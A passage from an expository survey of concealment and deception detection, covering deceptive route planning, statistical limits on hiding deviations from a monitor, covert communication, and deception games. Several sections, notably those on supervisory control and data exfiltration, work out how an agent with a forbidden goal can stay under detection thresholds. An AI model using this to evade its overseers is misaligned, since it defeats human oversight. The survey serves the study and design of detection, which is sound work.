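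Fu then applied the method to a grid of 25 cells, where a user wants to reach one corner and an attacker wants to reach another. The agent sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell, and the defender's sensors switch on and off at random. When the sensors reported only whether the agent was somewhere in the area they covered, and the defender could not see the agent's actions, the attacker had a perfectly hidden strategy from five or eight of the starting cells, depending on which areas the sensors covered. In one of the layouts where the number was eight, replacing the sensors with ones that give the exact position reduced it to five, and letting the defender also see the agent's actions reduced it to zero. In the other two layouts, seeing the actions reduced the number to zero even with the less precise sensors.

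Seeing the target's actions makes such a difference here because moves sometimes slip. An attacker in a suspicious cell looks like a user who slipped there while heading elsewhere, unless the defender can see which way the attacker tried to move. If moves never slipped, the defender could mostly work out the actions from the positions.

Fu's result is weaker than it may sound, in both directions. The defender accepts any behaviour that an ordinary user could produce, however improbable. An ordinary user could slip the same way ten times in a row, so this defender would not raise the alarm, though one that multiplied likelihoods soon would. A count of zero, meanwhile, rules out only strategies that are certain to succeed. An attacker willing to accept a 95% chance of getting through may still have a good strategy from every one of those cells.

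### Human observers

Savas and colleagues tested deceptive routes on people. Their planner models an observer who expects a certain degree of efficiency from the target, similar to β in the previous section. It searches for the route that makes a false goal seem most likely relative to the real one.

In the first study, 320 people recruited online each saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of a route across a small grid with obstacles and two possible goals, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The new planner's routes produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as the routes of an older method, which starts with the shortest route and improves it bit by bit. People kept guessing wrong for up to about half of the new planner's routes, and the same was true when the target visited the false goal first. The older method's routes revealed the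 goal after a quarter of their length.

The second study had four possible goals and 240 participants. Visiting the nearest false goal first did not help, because that goal was already on the shortest route. The new planner did clearly better than this strategy, but on people's first guesses it did not differ significantly from the older method. When Savas and colleagues also asked for the second most likely goal, people who saw the new planner's routes left the real goal out of both answers more often than people who saw the older method's routes. For an observer who can guard two places, this mistake is more damaging than getting only the first guess wrong.

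People do fall for these routes, at least the first time, but each participant judged only one picture and had no chance to learn from a mistake. People also know many ways to hide a destination themselves. Masters and Sardina cite a pencil-and-paper study in which Jian and colleagues asked people to draw a route as if they were being watched and wanted to conceal where they were going. The drawings contained 38 recognisable strategies, including heading straight for a decoy. A guard who has tried this exercise might be harder to fool than an online volunteer.

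An observer can also protect itself by assuming less about how the target moves. In Savas and colleagues' simulations, an observer that expects the target to wander more or less at random can't be misled, and the target does best to take the shortest route. But this observer is of little use, since it considers all goals about equally likely whatever it sees, even when the target isn't trying to deceive it. An observer that expects more purposeful movement learns faster from a direct route, but a feint also misleads it faster.

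### Observers that learn

Masters and Sardina thought it was reasonable to assume a naive observer for a first or only encounter, but they expected an observer who met the same target repeatedly to adapt. Cao and colleagues tested this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (May 2026) with a series of 400 encounters, which they repeated 100 times.

The observer is a small neural network first trained on shortest routes. In each encounter, a target crosses a large grid to one of five possible goals. The observer sees the first 40% to 60% of the route and assigns each goal a probability. Afterwards, it receives the full route and the true goal and updates its model. The target is told the observer's probabilities.

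Cao and colleagues compared several kinds of target. One used the method of *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), which keeps the real goal ambiguous in much the same way every time. This target hid its goal well at first because the observer had never seen a deceptive route. Over repeated encounters, the observer learned to associate the early part of the route with the goal that followed, and the deception gradually stopped working.

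A second target changed its behaviour after every encounter in response to the observer's last answer. It also lost ground steadily, because each change was aimed at the observer it had just met, which had learned something new by the next encounter. Cao and colleagues designed the most successful target to anticipate this learning. Every two encounters, it revised its starting strategy so that its next adjustments would still work after the observer's next round of learning. Its routes became more varied over time and slightly longer, and throughout the 400 encounters the observer gave its real goal a lower probability than it gave any other target's.

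In a further test by Cao and colleagues, pirates chased the target by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. The test used targets and observers taken from the main experiment after 50, 200 and 400 encounters. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught every kind of target more often, including the one that anticipated the observer's learning. The capture rate rose most slowly for that target, so adapting helped it evade capture for longer, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have kept doing so over thousands of encounters.

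It is also not quite clear what the observer learned, because the paper's description leaves open whether the target's real goal changed between encounters or stayed the same throughout a series. If it stayed the same, the observer could have improved just by remembering the goal from the previous encounter, without getting any better at recognizing feints.

### How often does an observer learn the truth?

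The observer in this experiment had an advantage that many real ones lack, because it learned the true goal after every single encounter. (The target had an unusual advantage too. Robbers do not normally tell a security firm which street they were waiting in.)

Some real observers do get this kind of feedback. Cao and colleagues give the example of trucks carrying cash through a city. Anyone who follows such a truck for long enough will see where it stops. Masters and Sardina describe an experiment by Shim and Arkin with robotic "squirrels" that visited empty caches when they believed a competitor was watching. The deceptive robots kept their food significantly longer than honest ones. But a competitor that raids an empty cache immediately learns that it chose wrong, and could use this next time.

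Feedback is much poorer when the target can abandon its plan or carry it out unseen. The Soviet Union did not attack China in September 1969, but the CIA analysts who followed the Sino-Soviet crisis did not learn from this whether Moscow had been planning to. Such analysts also see only a handful of crises in a career, not 400.

Successful concealment can also distort the data used to infer intent. Suppose that 1,000 sessions on a computer network look the same and 50 of them belong to intruders. If the security team eventually discovers only ten of the intruders, its records will list the other 40 as harmless. A program trained on these records will estimate that 1% of such sessions are hostile, instead of the true 5%. More data of the same kind will increase its confidence in the wrong figure. Fu's hidden attacks would have this effect if nobody discovered them afterwards, and the error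 grows as attackers get better at hiding.

A target can also deliberately distort what an algorithm learns from past behavior. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, 2020) studies a defender who learns from past attacks by several attackers, as when rangers plan patrols around the places where poachers have struck. One attacker chooses its attacks partly to mislead the defender about how attackers behave. Although it controls only part of the data, it gains significantly in the experiments, and the defender loses. In the ranger example, the rangers know where each recorded attack took place but wrongly assume that these attacks show what the poachers want.

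## Can a plan be hidden so well that no analysis finds it?

Fu's attacker could hide with certainty because the defender accepted anything an ordinary user might do, however improbable. A defender that weighs probabilities is harder to fool, and statistics puts a number on how much harder. Treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. If the target is innocent, the observer's evidence follows one probability distribution, P₀. If the target is hostile, it follows another, P₁. The total variation distance between them is half the sum, over every possible piece of evidence x, of the gap between its two probabilities:

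TV = ½ Σ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)|

TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. In the border example, the probability of quiet is 0.9 in peacetime and 0.1 before an open attack, so TV is 0.8. It falls to 0.4 if half of attackers conceal their preparations, and to 0 if they all do.

The best possible test picks whichever hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. Its false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to 1 − TV, so if innocent and hostile targets are equally common, no method can be wrong less than (1 − TV)/2 of the time. With a TV of 0.1, the error rate is at least 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A neural network or a panel of experts can't beat this limit, because the best test already uses exact knowledge of both distributions. Real observers usually know much less about P₁.

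If one target in ten is hostile, an observer who never raises the alarm is wrong 10% of the time. If the total variation distance between the observed behavior of hostile and non-hostile targets is 0.1, no method can reduce that error rate below 9%.

### Why small deviations add up

TV is awkward to calculate for a long record of behaviour, so theorists often work with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

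D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) ln(P₀(x)/P₁(x))

D is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, or roughly how much the observer learns from one observation. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(D/2), so a target that keeps D below 0.02 keeps TV below 0.1. Swapping P₀ and P₁ changes the value of D, but the same bound holds.

Two properties of D determine how far a patient target can deviate from innocent behaviour without being detected. First, D over n independent observations is n times its value for one. Second, for a small deviation δ, D is approximately cδ², where c is larger when innocent behaviour varies less. A small deviation therefore adds very little to D in any one observation, but over n observations the total is about ncδ². To hold this total constant, the target has to shrink δ in proportion to 1/√n, so its total deviation, nδ, grows only as √n.

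Suppose an employee's hourly uploads follow a bell curve with a known average and a standard deviation of 100 MB. An intruder using the employee's account adds some stolen data every hour.

| Hours watched | Lowest possible error rate if the intruder takes 10 MB an hour | Most the intruder can take in total while errors stay at 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 25 MB |
| 100 | 31% | 250 MB |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 790 MB |
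| 10,000 | 0.00003% | 2.5 GB |

If the thief takes a fixed 10 MB an hour, the theft is almost undetectable on the first day but practically certain to be detected within 14 months. Slowing down helps, but taking a hundred times as many hours lets the thief steal only ten times as much at the same risk of detection. Using ten accounts instead of one lets the thief steal only about three times as much at that risk if the security team combines the accounts' records.

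The squared term also means that a thief can take more data for the same increase in D by spreading the theft out. Taking 10 MB in each of 100 hours adds as much to D as taking 100 MB in a single hour, but yields ten times the data. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) uses the same squared relationship for an observer that has to hide its probing from an eavesdropper. Each probe uses up part of a fixed budget in proportion to the square of its intensity.

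All of this requires innocent behaviour that the target can blend into. If the plan needs an action that innocent people never take, such as opening a vault at night, every occurrence is conclusive evidence of the plan. To keep the chance of discovery below 10%, the target must limit the expected total of such actions to about 0.1, whether the observer watches for a day or ten years.

### The square-root law of covert communication

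The exact form of this result comes from research on radio communication. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who wants to get a message to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens. Willie only has to decide whether the noise contains a signal; he doesn't have to read the message.

Alice can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel while keeping the sum of Willie's two error rates as close to 1 as she likes. To do this, she transmits longer messages more weakly, with power proportional to 1/√n. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either Willie detects her almost certainly or Bob can't decode the message reliably. To detect her in this case, Willie doesn't need to know anything about her code, because he can compare the average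 power he receives with a threshold.

The law assumes that both Bob's and Willie's channels have random noise of constant power, and that Willie knows how strong his own noise is. Alice must know a minimum level for Willie's noise; otherwise, the number of bits she can send grows more slowly than √n. She and Bob must also share a secret in advance, because if Willie knew the code, he could look for it just as Bob does. In the simplest scheme, the secret is far longer than the message, but Bash and colleagues describe another that needs somewhat more than √n secret bits.

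A similar law holds for steganography, which hides messages in files such as images. The number of symbols that a sender can safely alter grows with the square root of the file's length. Bash and colleagues attribute both laws to D being quadratic for small deviations. They also show that the radio law still holds if Willie knows in advance how likely Alice is to transmit.

This limit no longer holds if Willie is unsure what his own noise looks like. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which the hidden message could then grow in proportion to n. The same can happen on the computer network. Suppose the security team knows only that the employee's average lies somewhere within a 5 MB range. If the true average is at the bottom of that range, an intruder can add 5 MB every hour and keep the average within it, taking 50 GB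 in 10,000 hours instead of 2.5 GB. But the intruder may not know where in the range the true average lies. The 2016 paper makes a similar objection to the earlier work, which assumed that the noise was at the level worst for Willie. That assumption doesn't guarantee the sender any particular degree of concealment.

*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists two other ways around the law. A friendly jammer can add unpredictable noise, or the sender can know the current state of the channel. For a target, the equivalent of a jammer would be an accomplice who makes the innocent background more erratic.

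### Reaching a forbidden goal within the rules

Control theorists use the same quantities to plan behaviour. In *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025), the planner limits D because the error rates of the best test, which an attacker would naturally want to raise, are generally hard to calculate. The paper warns that D may be a poor measure of stealth over a short period.

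*Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies an agent that is supposed to follow a permitted policy but has a goal of its own. The supervisor sees where the agent goes but not which actions it chooses. In the paper's smallest example, the permitted action leads to a forbidden state 10% of the time, and another action always leads there. An agent that always takes the second action has a D of 2.30. If it settles for reaching the forbidden state 20% of the time, it can take the second action only 11% of the time, and D drops to 0.04. TV is then about 0.1, so a supervisor who sees one attempt can do little better than guess.

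Their larger example is a 20-by-20 grid on which 30% of moves go astray. An agent following the permitted policy visits a yellow cell and then a green one, and enters a red cell by accident about three times in 100,000. The agent in the example wants a 30% chance of reaching the red cell. Under its least conspicuous policy, it follows the rules exactly until it reaches the yellow cell, because any earlier deviation would stand out. It then heads for the red cell, and the supervisor may mistake the wrong moves for accidents. At one point it steers away from the permitted direction to reach a part of the grid where the permitted moves lead towards the red cell anyway.

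This policy has a D of 2.975, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) instead uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which states that the two error rates add up to at least ½e^(−D). With equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents, this guarantees only that the error rate is at least 1.3%, and Karabag and colleagues call the policy easy to detect. When they loosened the permitted policy so that it strayed into the red cell 0.7% of the time, D fell to 0.899, which raises the guaranteed minimum error rate to 10%.

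A supervisor who knows that the red cell is forbidden can also watch the red cell. This flags 30% of deceptive agents and almost no honest ones. Total variation distance (TV) is always at least as large as the difference in how often the two kinds of target produce any given visible event, so a target can't make a rare outcome common and hide it from someone watching for it.

This matters for the paper's San Francisco example, where an agent wants to patrol the intersection with the most crime while driving like everyone else. An average driver passes through it on 28% of trips, and the agent on at least 90%. The agent's routes look much like those of ordinary drivers who happened to pass there unusually often. But an observer who counted visits there over 100 trips would expect about 28 and find about 90, so the disguise works only while the observer has no reason to single out that intersection.

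The supervisor can also change the rules. In the smallest example, it can permit a different action that never leads to the forbidden state, so a single visit there exposes the agent and D is infinite. The supervisor can't always rule out the forbidden state this way. On a 4-by-4 grid with the same unreliable moves, the best permitted policy that Karabag and colleagues found still let the agent have a 30% chance of reaching a forbidden cell with a D of 0.150. By Pinsker's inequality, any test of a single run would be wrong at least 36% of the time. The supervisor's planning problem is also much harder than the agent's.

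### Testing while the evidence comes in

An observer can decide how long a record it needs as the observations come in. In a sequential probability ratio test, it multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and stops when the product is high enough to accuse the target or low enough to clear it. Setting these thresholds at 99 and 1/99 can keep both error rates at or below 1%.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that the speed of such tests depends on the average KL divergence per step. With the thresholds above, the security team would need about 900 hours on average to catch an intruder who takes 10 MB an hour from the start, and would lose 9 GB by then. If the intruder took only 5 MB an hour, the team would need about 3,600 hours and would lose 18 GB. The team would almost certainly catch the intruder in both cases, but perhaps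 too late for it to matter.

A target may also behave innocently for months before its behavior changes. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) describes the standard goal for a test in this situation, which is to minimize the worst-case average delay in detecting the change while keeping false alarms within a fixed limit.

*Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds the likelihood ratio into the target's planning. The target follows a planned course but adds disturbances to its movements to mislead an observer. The observer sees every position, knows the pattern of the disturbances and runs a sequential test with thresholds of 99 and 1/99. Over 20 steps, the target could deviate at an intensity of 0.04, on a scale where the maximum was 0.5, with less than a 2% chance at each step that the test exposed it.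 In one simulated run, the test detected deception at intensities of 0.2 and above. Stronger deception also made the target worse at its main task.

The observer in this experiment knows the pattern but tests for it only at full strength, which makes it weaker than it sounds. A deviation that is closer to no deviation than to the full pattern lowers the likelihood ratio on average, so the longer this observer watches a mild deception, the lower the probability of deception it tends to assign. An observer that averaged the ratio over several possible strengths would do better, although 20 noisy steps might still be too few.

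An observer who knows nothing about the pattern can only look for anomalies. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025) points out that a hostile policy may then fall on the same side of the detector's boundary as the innocent one. If it does, more data only makes the wrong verdict more certain.

The observer can also use knowledge of the pattern against the target. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) models an observer who plants false beliefs about the pattern in the target's planning, so that the target's attempts at misdirection reveal more of its real objective.

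### A radar that hides what it wants

Sometimes the target's activity is obvious and only its objective is secret. A cognitive radar, for example, adjusts its signals to the situation by maximising some measure of performance with limited resources. An aircraft that worked out this measure could jam the radar more effectively. It can try to infer the measure by manoeuvring in different ways and recording how the radar responds.

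Economists can check such data with a revealed-preference test. Suppose a shopper buys tea when coffee is cheaper and coffee when tea is cheaper. If the shopper would always rather have money left over, no stable preference explains both choices. Afriat's theorem turns this idea into a set of linear inequalities that has a solution exactly when some objective explains all the choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that the solutions give a set of possible objectives rather than one. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) extended the test to noisy measurements and showed how an observer can choose its probes to sharpen the test.

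*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes a radar that deliberately responds a little worse than it could, choosing its errors so that its real objective only just satisfies the inequalities. This puts the real objective near the edge of the set of objectives that satisfy them, so an observer who looks for the best-fitting objective will choose another one. In simulations with 50 probes, small losses in performance largely hid the objective. The deviations needed were about ten times smaller for one objective than for another. With noisy measurements, the most extreme masking made the radar respond identically to every probe, which hid the objective most but also reduced performance most.

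The radar needs to know which test the observer uses, and the observer must not suspect any masking. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of a suspicious observer to future work. Unless the masking is complete, the true objective also stays in the observer's set of candidate objectives, so an observer who kept the whole set instead of picking one would be uncertain but not misled. The radar gives up less than a target that limits TV, partly because it only has to defeat one test, while a limit on TV protects against every possible test.

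### Plans that are too big to hide

More data never lowers D or TV, so another sensor never hurts an observer who knows both distributions. How much it helps depends on the source of the noise. If the noise is measurement error, four independent sensors halve it, and the intruder can then take only half as much. But the employee's uploads really do vary by 100 MB, so a second meter on the same cable would record the same variation. A log of which files the employee opened might immediately separate theft from ordinary work.

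A plan stays within the limit if it can succeed with deviations that are small compared with the normal variation in innocent behaviour. A thief who wants a 256-bit encryption key needs to smuggle out 32 bytes, which would disappear in an hour of the employee's traffic. A dormant mole doesn't deviate at all, and neither does a convoy going up the middle of the grid, as long as convoys bound for the other goal use that road just as often. In the last two cases TV is zero until the target acts or turns, so no analysis of the earlier behaviour would help.

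Copying a company's entire archive in a week exceeds the limit on what can be hidden. So does a fraud that takes 1% of every payment for years, provided the auditors know what the payments should average. An invasion is even harder to hide because it needs fuel, ammunition, hospitals and thousands of soldiers near the border within a few weeks, so the army can't spread the movement over a decade. But the army can hold an exercise of the same size every autumn, which makes large movements normal in peacetime. The observer then has to find something that an invasion needs and an exercise doesn't.

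## What can an observer learn when both sides expect deception?

An observer that expects deception has to decide how much weight to give evidence that the target may have arranged. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) studies this decision in a small military game. The observer is an attacker who has to strike one of two sites, A or B. The target is a defender who divides three units between the sites and can camouflage each unit or leave it in the open. The defender's secret is which site is better defended.

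Suppose the attacker sends ten aircraft. It loses none at an undefended site, four at a site with one unit, eight at a site with two and all ten at a site with three. Without surveillance, the attacker does best to choose a site by coin toss. The defender does best to put two units at one site and one at the other, choosing the stronger site at random. The attacker then loses six aircraft on average.

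Now suppose the attacker sees every unit in the open and no camouflaged ones, so the defender controls everything it sees. Hespanha and colleagues distinguish three kinds of response. A naive attacker avoids the site where it sees a unit. A counter-deception attacker strikes that site, on the theory that the defender would only show a unit at the weaker one. A blind attacker ignores what it sees and tosses a coin. If the defender splits its units two and one, the attacker's average losses are:

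| Attacker | Unit shown at the stronger site | Unit shown at the weaker site | Nothing shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Counter-deception | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Blind | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A defender that knows it faces a naive attacker will show a unit at the weaker site, and one that knows it faces a counter-deception attacker will show a unit at the stronger site. The blind attacker gives the defender nothing to exploit. It loses six aircraft, the same as without surveillance, and no other policy guarantees fewer losses. The defender could, for example, show a unit at the stronger site half the time and at the weaker site otherwise. The attacker would then see a real unit in its real position, but the likelihood ratio would be 1, so the sighting would not help it tell which site was weaker.

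The defender gains nothing from its control over the evidence either, because the attacker can always decide by tossing a coin. Hespanha and colleagues describe a paradox in which a defender with too much power to manipulate the evidence can't use that power against an intelligent attacker, who stops paying attention to the evidence.

### When can the attacker believe its sensors?

In practice, camouflage sometimes fails. Let p be the chance that the attacker detects a shown unit and q the chance that it detects a hidden one. A deceptive defender hides two units at the stronger site and shows one at the weaker site. The attacker misses both hidden units with probability (1 − q)², so it detects something at the stronger site with probability 2q − q², and something at the weaker site with probability p. It can take its observations at face value if

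2q − q² ≥ p

Suppose q is 0.6 and p is 0.8. The left side is 0.84, so the condition holds and the naive policy is best. But the attacker's average loss only falls from 6 aircraft to 5.92. If the attacker detects something at just one site, there is a 57% chance that site is the stronger one. So even when the condition holds, a detection may be only very weak evidence that a site is the stronger one.

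If q is only 0.3, the left side is 0.51 and the condition fails. A naive attacker would now lose 6.58 aircraft against a defender that always showed a unit at the weaker site. But that defender would be predictable, and a counter-deception attacker would lose only 5.42. The defender therefore does best to show the decoy 42% of the time and hide all three units the rest of the time. This makes the observations worthless, and the attacker again loses six.

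When p is 0.8, camouflage has to fail at least 55% of the time before the attacker can trust what it sees. Hespanha and colleagues point out that the condition for trust is not met over a large range of values. It is not met for two-thirds of the possible combinations in which shown units are at least as easy to detect as hidden ones, although some combinations are surely more common in practice.

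Unreliable observations can still help the attacker if deception weakens the defense. Suppose one unit shoots down only two aircraft and two units only five, while three still shoot down all ten. Without surveillance, the defender would put all three units at one site, and the attacker would lose five aircraft on average. With q at 0.3 and p at 0.8, that average falls to 3.7, even though the condition fails. *Application and Value of Deception*, a later book chapter on the same game, explains that the defender has to split its units to deceive, which leaves even the stronger site poorly protected. But if it keeps them together, the attacker may spot them and strike the empty site. In this example, the defender keeps them together only 12% of the time. The attacker benefits mainly because its surveillance pushes the defender into splitting its units, and much less from learning where they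 are.

### Messages that cost nothing

A defender that controls everything the attacker sees is much like someone sending a letter to an enemy. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and the receiver can't check them. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that such situations always have a babbling equilibrium, in which the message has no connection with the truth and the receiver ignores it. The sender has no reason to inform a receiver who ignores every message, and the receiver has no reason to listen to uninformative messages. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. The blind attacker and the defender that hides everything are in a babbling equilibrium.

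Messages can be informative when the two sides want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. For example, suppose an ally needs between 0 and 100 trucks, with every number equally likely. The commander wants to send exactly what the ally needs, the ally wants ten more than that, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between what it wants and what is sent. If the commander believed any number the ally gave, the ally would exaggerate. But the ally can credibly say whether it needs more or less than 30. The commander then sends 65 trucks if the answer is more and 15 if it is less, the midpoints of the two ranges. An ally that needs exactly 30 wants 40, so it is equally unhappy with 15 and 65. An ally that needs any other number does better by telling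 the truth.

If the ally wanted 25 extra trucks instead of ten, none of its claims would be credible. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

### Using a secret gives it away

A target usually has to act on its secret to profit from it, and the observer can learn from the action. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem using games that two players repeat many times and in which only one player knows the payoffs. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example that fits a smuggler and a guard.

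The smuggler's only buyer lives near either the north cove or the south cove, with equal probability, and never moves. The smuggler knows which. Each night, the smuggler lands at one cove and the guard leaves one cove unwatched. The smuggler earns 1 for landing at the buyer's cove while it is unwatched, and otherwise earns nothing. If the rows show where the smuggler lands (north, then south) and the columns show which cove the guard leaves unwatched (north, then south), the payoffs are

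Buyer in the north: (1, 0 / 0, 0)

Buyer in the south: (0, 0 / 0, 1)

The guard finds out each morning where the smuggler landed, but not whether there was a sale.

If the game lasts only one night, the smuggler should go to the buyer's cove. The guard can only guess, so the smuggler earns 1/2 on average. If the smuggler does the same every night, the guard learns where the buyer lives after the first night and watches that cove from then on, so the smuggler earns nothing more. The smuggler can instead choose a cove at random every night, ignoring where the buyer lives. Half of these landings are at the buyer's cove, and half of those are unwatched, so the smuggler earns 1/4 a night. Aumann and Maschler proved that no strategy does better in the long run.

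Over a few nights, the smuggler can do a little better by hiding the secret until near the end and then using it. *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) calculates the best possible results and reports a laboratory test of the game with 33 pairs of people. The paper's payoffs are ten times as large as those used here, so the table divides them by ten.

| Nights | Nightly average if the secret is used from the start | Best possible nightly average | Average in the laboratory |
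| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.25 | – |

The people in the smuggler's role found it hard to ignore what they knew. In the five-round games, they made the choice that matched their secret 58% of the time in the first round and 85% in the fourth, although the best strategy was to make it about half the time. Their opponents picked up some of the secret information. Informed players hid their secret badly but still earned more than players in a control group who had no secret. An observer facing a real person may therefore learn more than the theory predicts, though the participants were playing for only a few euros and were not trained smugglers.

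The guard benefits from watching even if the smuggler perfectly hides the buyer's location. If the guard never found out where the smuggler had landed, the smuggler could use the buyer's cove every night and earn 1/2. Because the guard does find out, the smuggler earns only half as much, even though the guard's 50% estimate of the buyer's location never changes. An observer in this position could easily and mistakenly conclude that its surveillance was useless because it had learned nothing.

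### How much should a target reveal?

Complete secrecy isn't always best for the target. Let u(p) be what it can earn per round by revealing nothing when the observer gives one of two possible secrets a probability of p. In the smuggler's game,

u(p) = p(1 − p)

The smuggler's payoff, u(p) = p(1 − p), is highest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as the guard becomes certain. But the target can also act so that p sometimes rises and sometimes falls. It can choose how far p moves each way, as long as the average stays the same, and it then earns the average of u at the new values. Aumann and Maschler's general result is that the target's best long-run payoff is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A concave function's graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Since p(1 − p) is concave, the smuggler can't gain by revealing information.

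In another of Renault's examples, the informed player earns nothing in the long run by revealing everything or nothing, but can earn 1 per round by revealing part of the secret. To do this, the player picks one of two actions at the start and repeats it forever, choosing the first action with probability 3/4 in one state of the world and 1/4 in the other. After the first round, the observer's estimate of the probability of the first state moves from 50% to either 75% or 25% and then stays there. The estimate is perfectly calibrated, but the observer has learned only what the informed player wanted it to learn.

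In other games, the target hides everything and then reveals everything at once. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) study a pursuit in which one player has a hidden capability. In every equilibrium, this player first moves the same way whichever capability it has, and later uses the real one openly. When the players' advantages changed over time, the best time to reveal it was sometimes partway through the chase. They only consider strategies that reveal the secret all at once, so they don't show whether revealing it gradually would work better. They also note that a player may no longer want to keep up the pretence once it knows which capability it has.

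### A defender that rewards only new progress

A target travelling towards a goal has less freedom than the smuggler, because it has to reach it. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya and colleagues use this constraint to design a simple rule for the observer. Each time the target moves, the observer sends defences to one of two goals and can't move them afterwards. The target wants as few defences as possible at its real goal.

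On the grid from the earlier sections, West and East are each ten steps from the start and eight steps apart. Suppose the observer initially thinks East is 60% likely and sends one unit of defences per step. The rule is to send the unit to East whenever the target gets closer to East than it has been before, and to West otherwise. (On a map where a move can be partly progress, the observer chooses East with a probability equal to the share of the move that counts as new progress.)

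A target heading for East gains nothing by deceiving this observer. It starts ten steps away and has to arrive, so it makes new progress exactly ten times on any route, and East ends up with ten units, as many as if the target had announced its goal. If the target first walks left, the observer sends some extra units to West, but East still gets ten. A naive observer is easier to fool. If it used the softmax formula with β = 1 and the same 60% starting estimate, and always defended the more likely goal, an East-bound target that walked up one column to the left would face only five units.

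The rule gives no such protection to West, the less likely goal. These are the units at West when a West-bound target arrives:

| Route to West | Steps | Naive observer | New-progress rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left first, then up | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Up the middle, then left | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Up one column to the right | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Up two columns to the right | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| By way of East | 18 | 4 | 8 |

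The target's best route is up the middle, which reduces the defences at West from ten units to four. A feint towards East makes a naive observer more confident in the wrong goal, but under this rule it adds to the defences at West, because every step back from East sends a unit to West. Rostobaya and colleagues found the same pattern on 20-by-20 maps with random obstacles, testing 200 at each obstacle density. Ambiguous routes worked better against the rule than exaggerated moves towards the false goal, and neither worked as well as the equilibrium route.

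In equilibrium, the East-bound target goes up the middle too. It gains nothing by doing so, but if it always turned right early, the observer could tell that any target still in the middle was heading for West. The observer therefore remains 60% sure that the target is heading for East until it turns. On some other maps, some East-bound targets leave the shared route early, and the observer's estimate that a target still on it is heading for East drops to exactly 50%. Expecting deception prevents a target heading for the likelier goal from gaining from a feint, but it doesn't help the observer discover the goal any sooner in these cases.

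The rule's average benefit can be small. On a 10-by-10 map with obstacles, Rostobaya and colleagues compared the rule with an observer that used a formula like the softmax and always defended the goal it thought more likely. Both observers faced the equilibrium target. On average, the rule put 11.4 units at the real goal and the alternative put 11 there. The difference was much larger for each goal taken separately. When the likelier goal was the real one, the rule put 15 units there and the alternative put 8.3. When the less likely goal was the real one, the rule put only six units there and the alternative put 15. The target was not trying to exploit the alternative observer, so the comparison probably understates the danger of using a predictable formula.

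*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. A defender knows which of two assets is real and reinforces one of them at each step, while an attacker watches and tries to reach the real one. In the paper's example, the attacker initially gives Asset 0 a 20% chance of being real. The defender reinforces Asset 0 on the first step with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it isn't, so seeing it reinforced raises the attacker's estimate to 53%. The defender then keeps reinforcing Asset 0, whether or not it is real, until the attacker reaches a fork. At 53%, the attacker expects the same result from either direction, so what it has learned doesn't help it choose.

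Secrecy improved the defender's result by 19% compared with a game in which the attacker knew which asset was real. Against this defender, an attacker that ignored the reinforcements and went straight to the asset that was 80% likely to be real at the start did as well as one that followed the equilibrium strategy. But a defender that expected to be ignored could have done slightly better by reinforcing the real asset every time. Here too, watching the defender helps the attacker mostly because it discourages the defender from openly reinforcing the real asset.

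### If the model of the conflict is wrong

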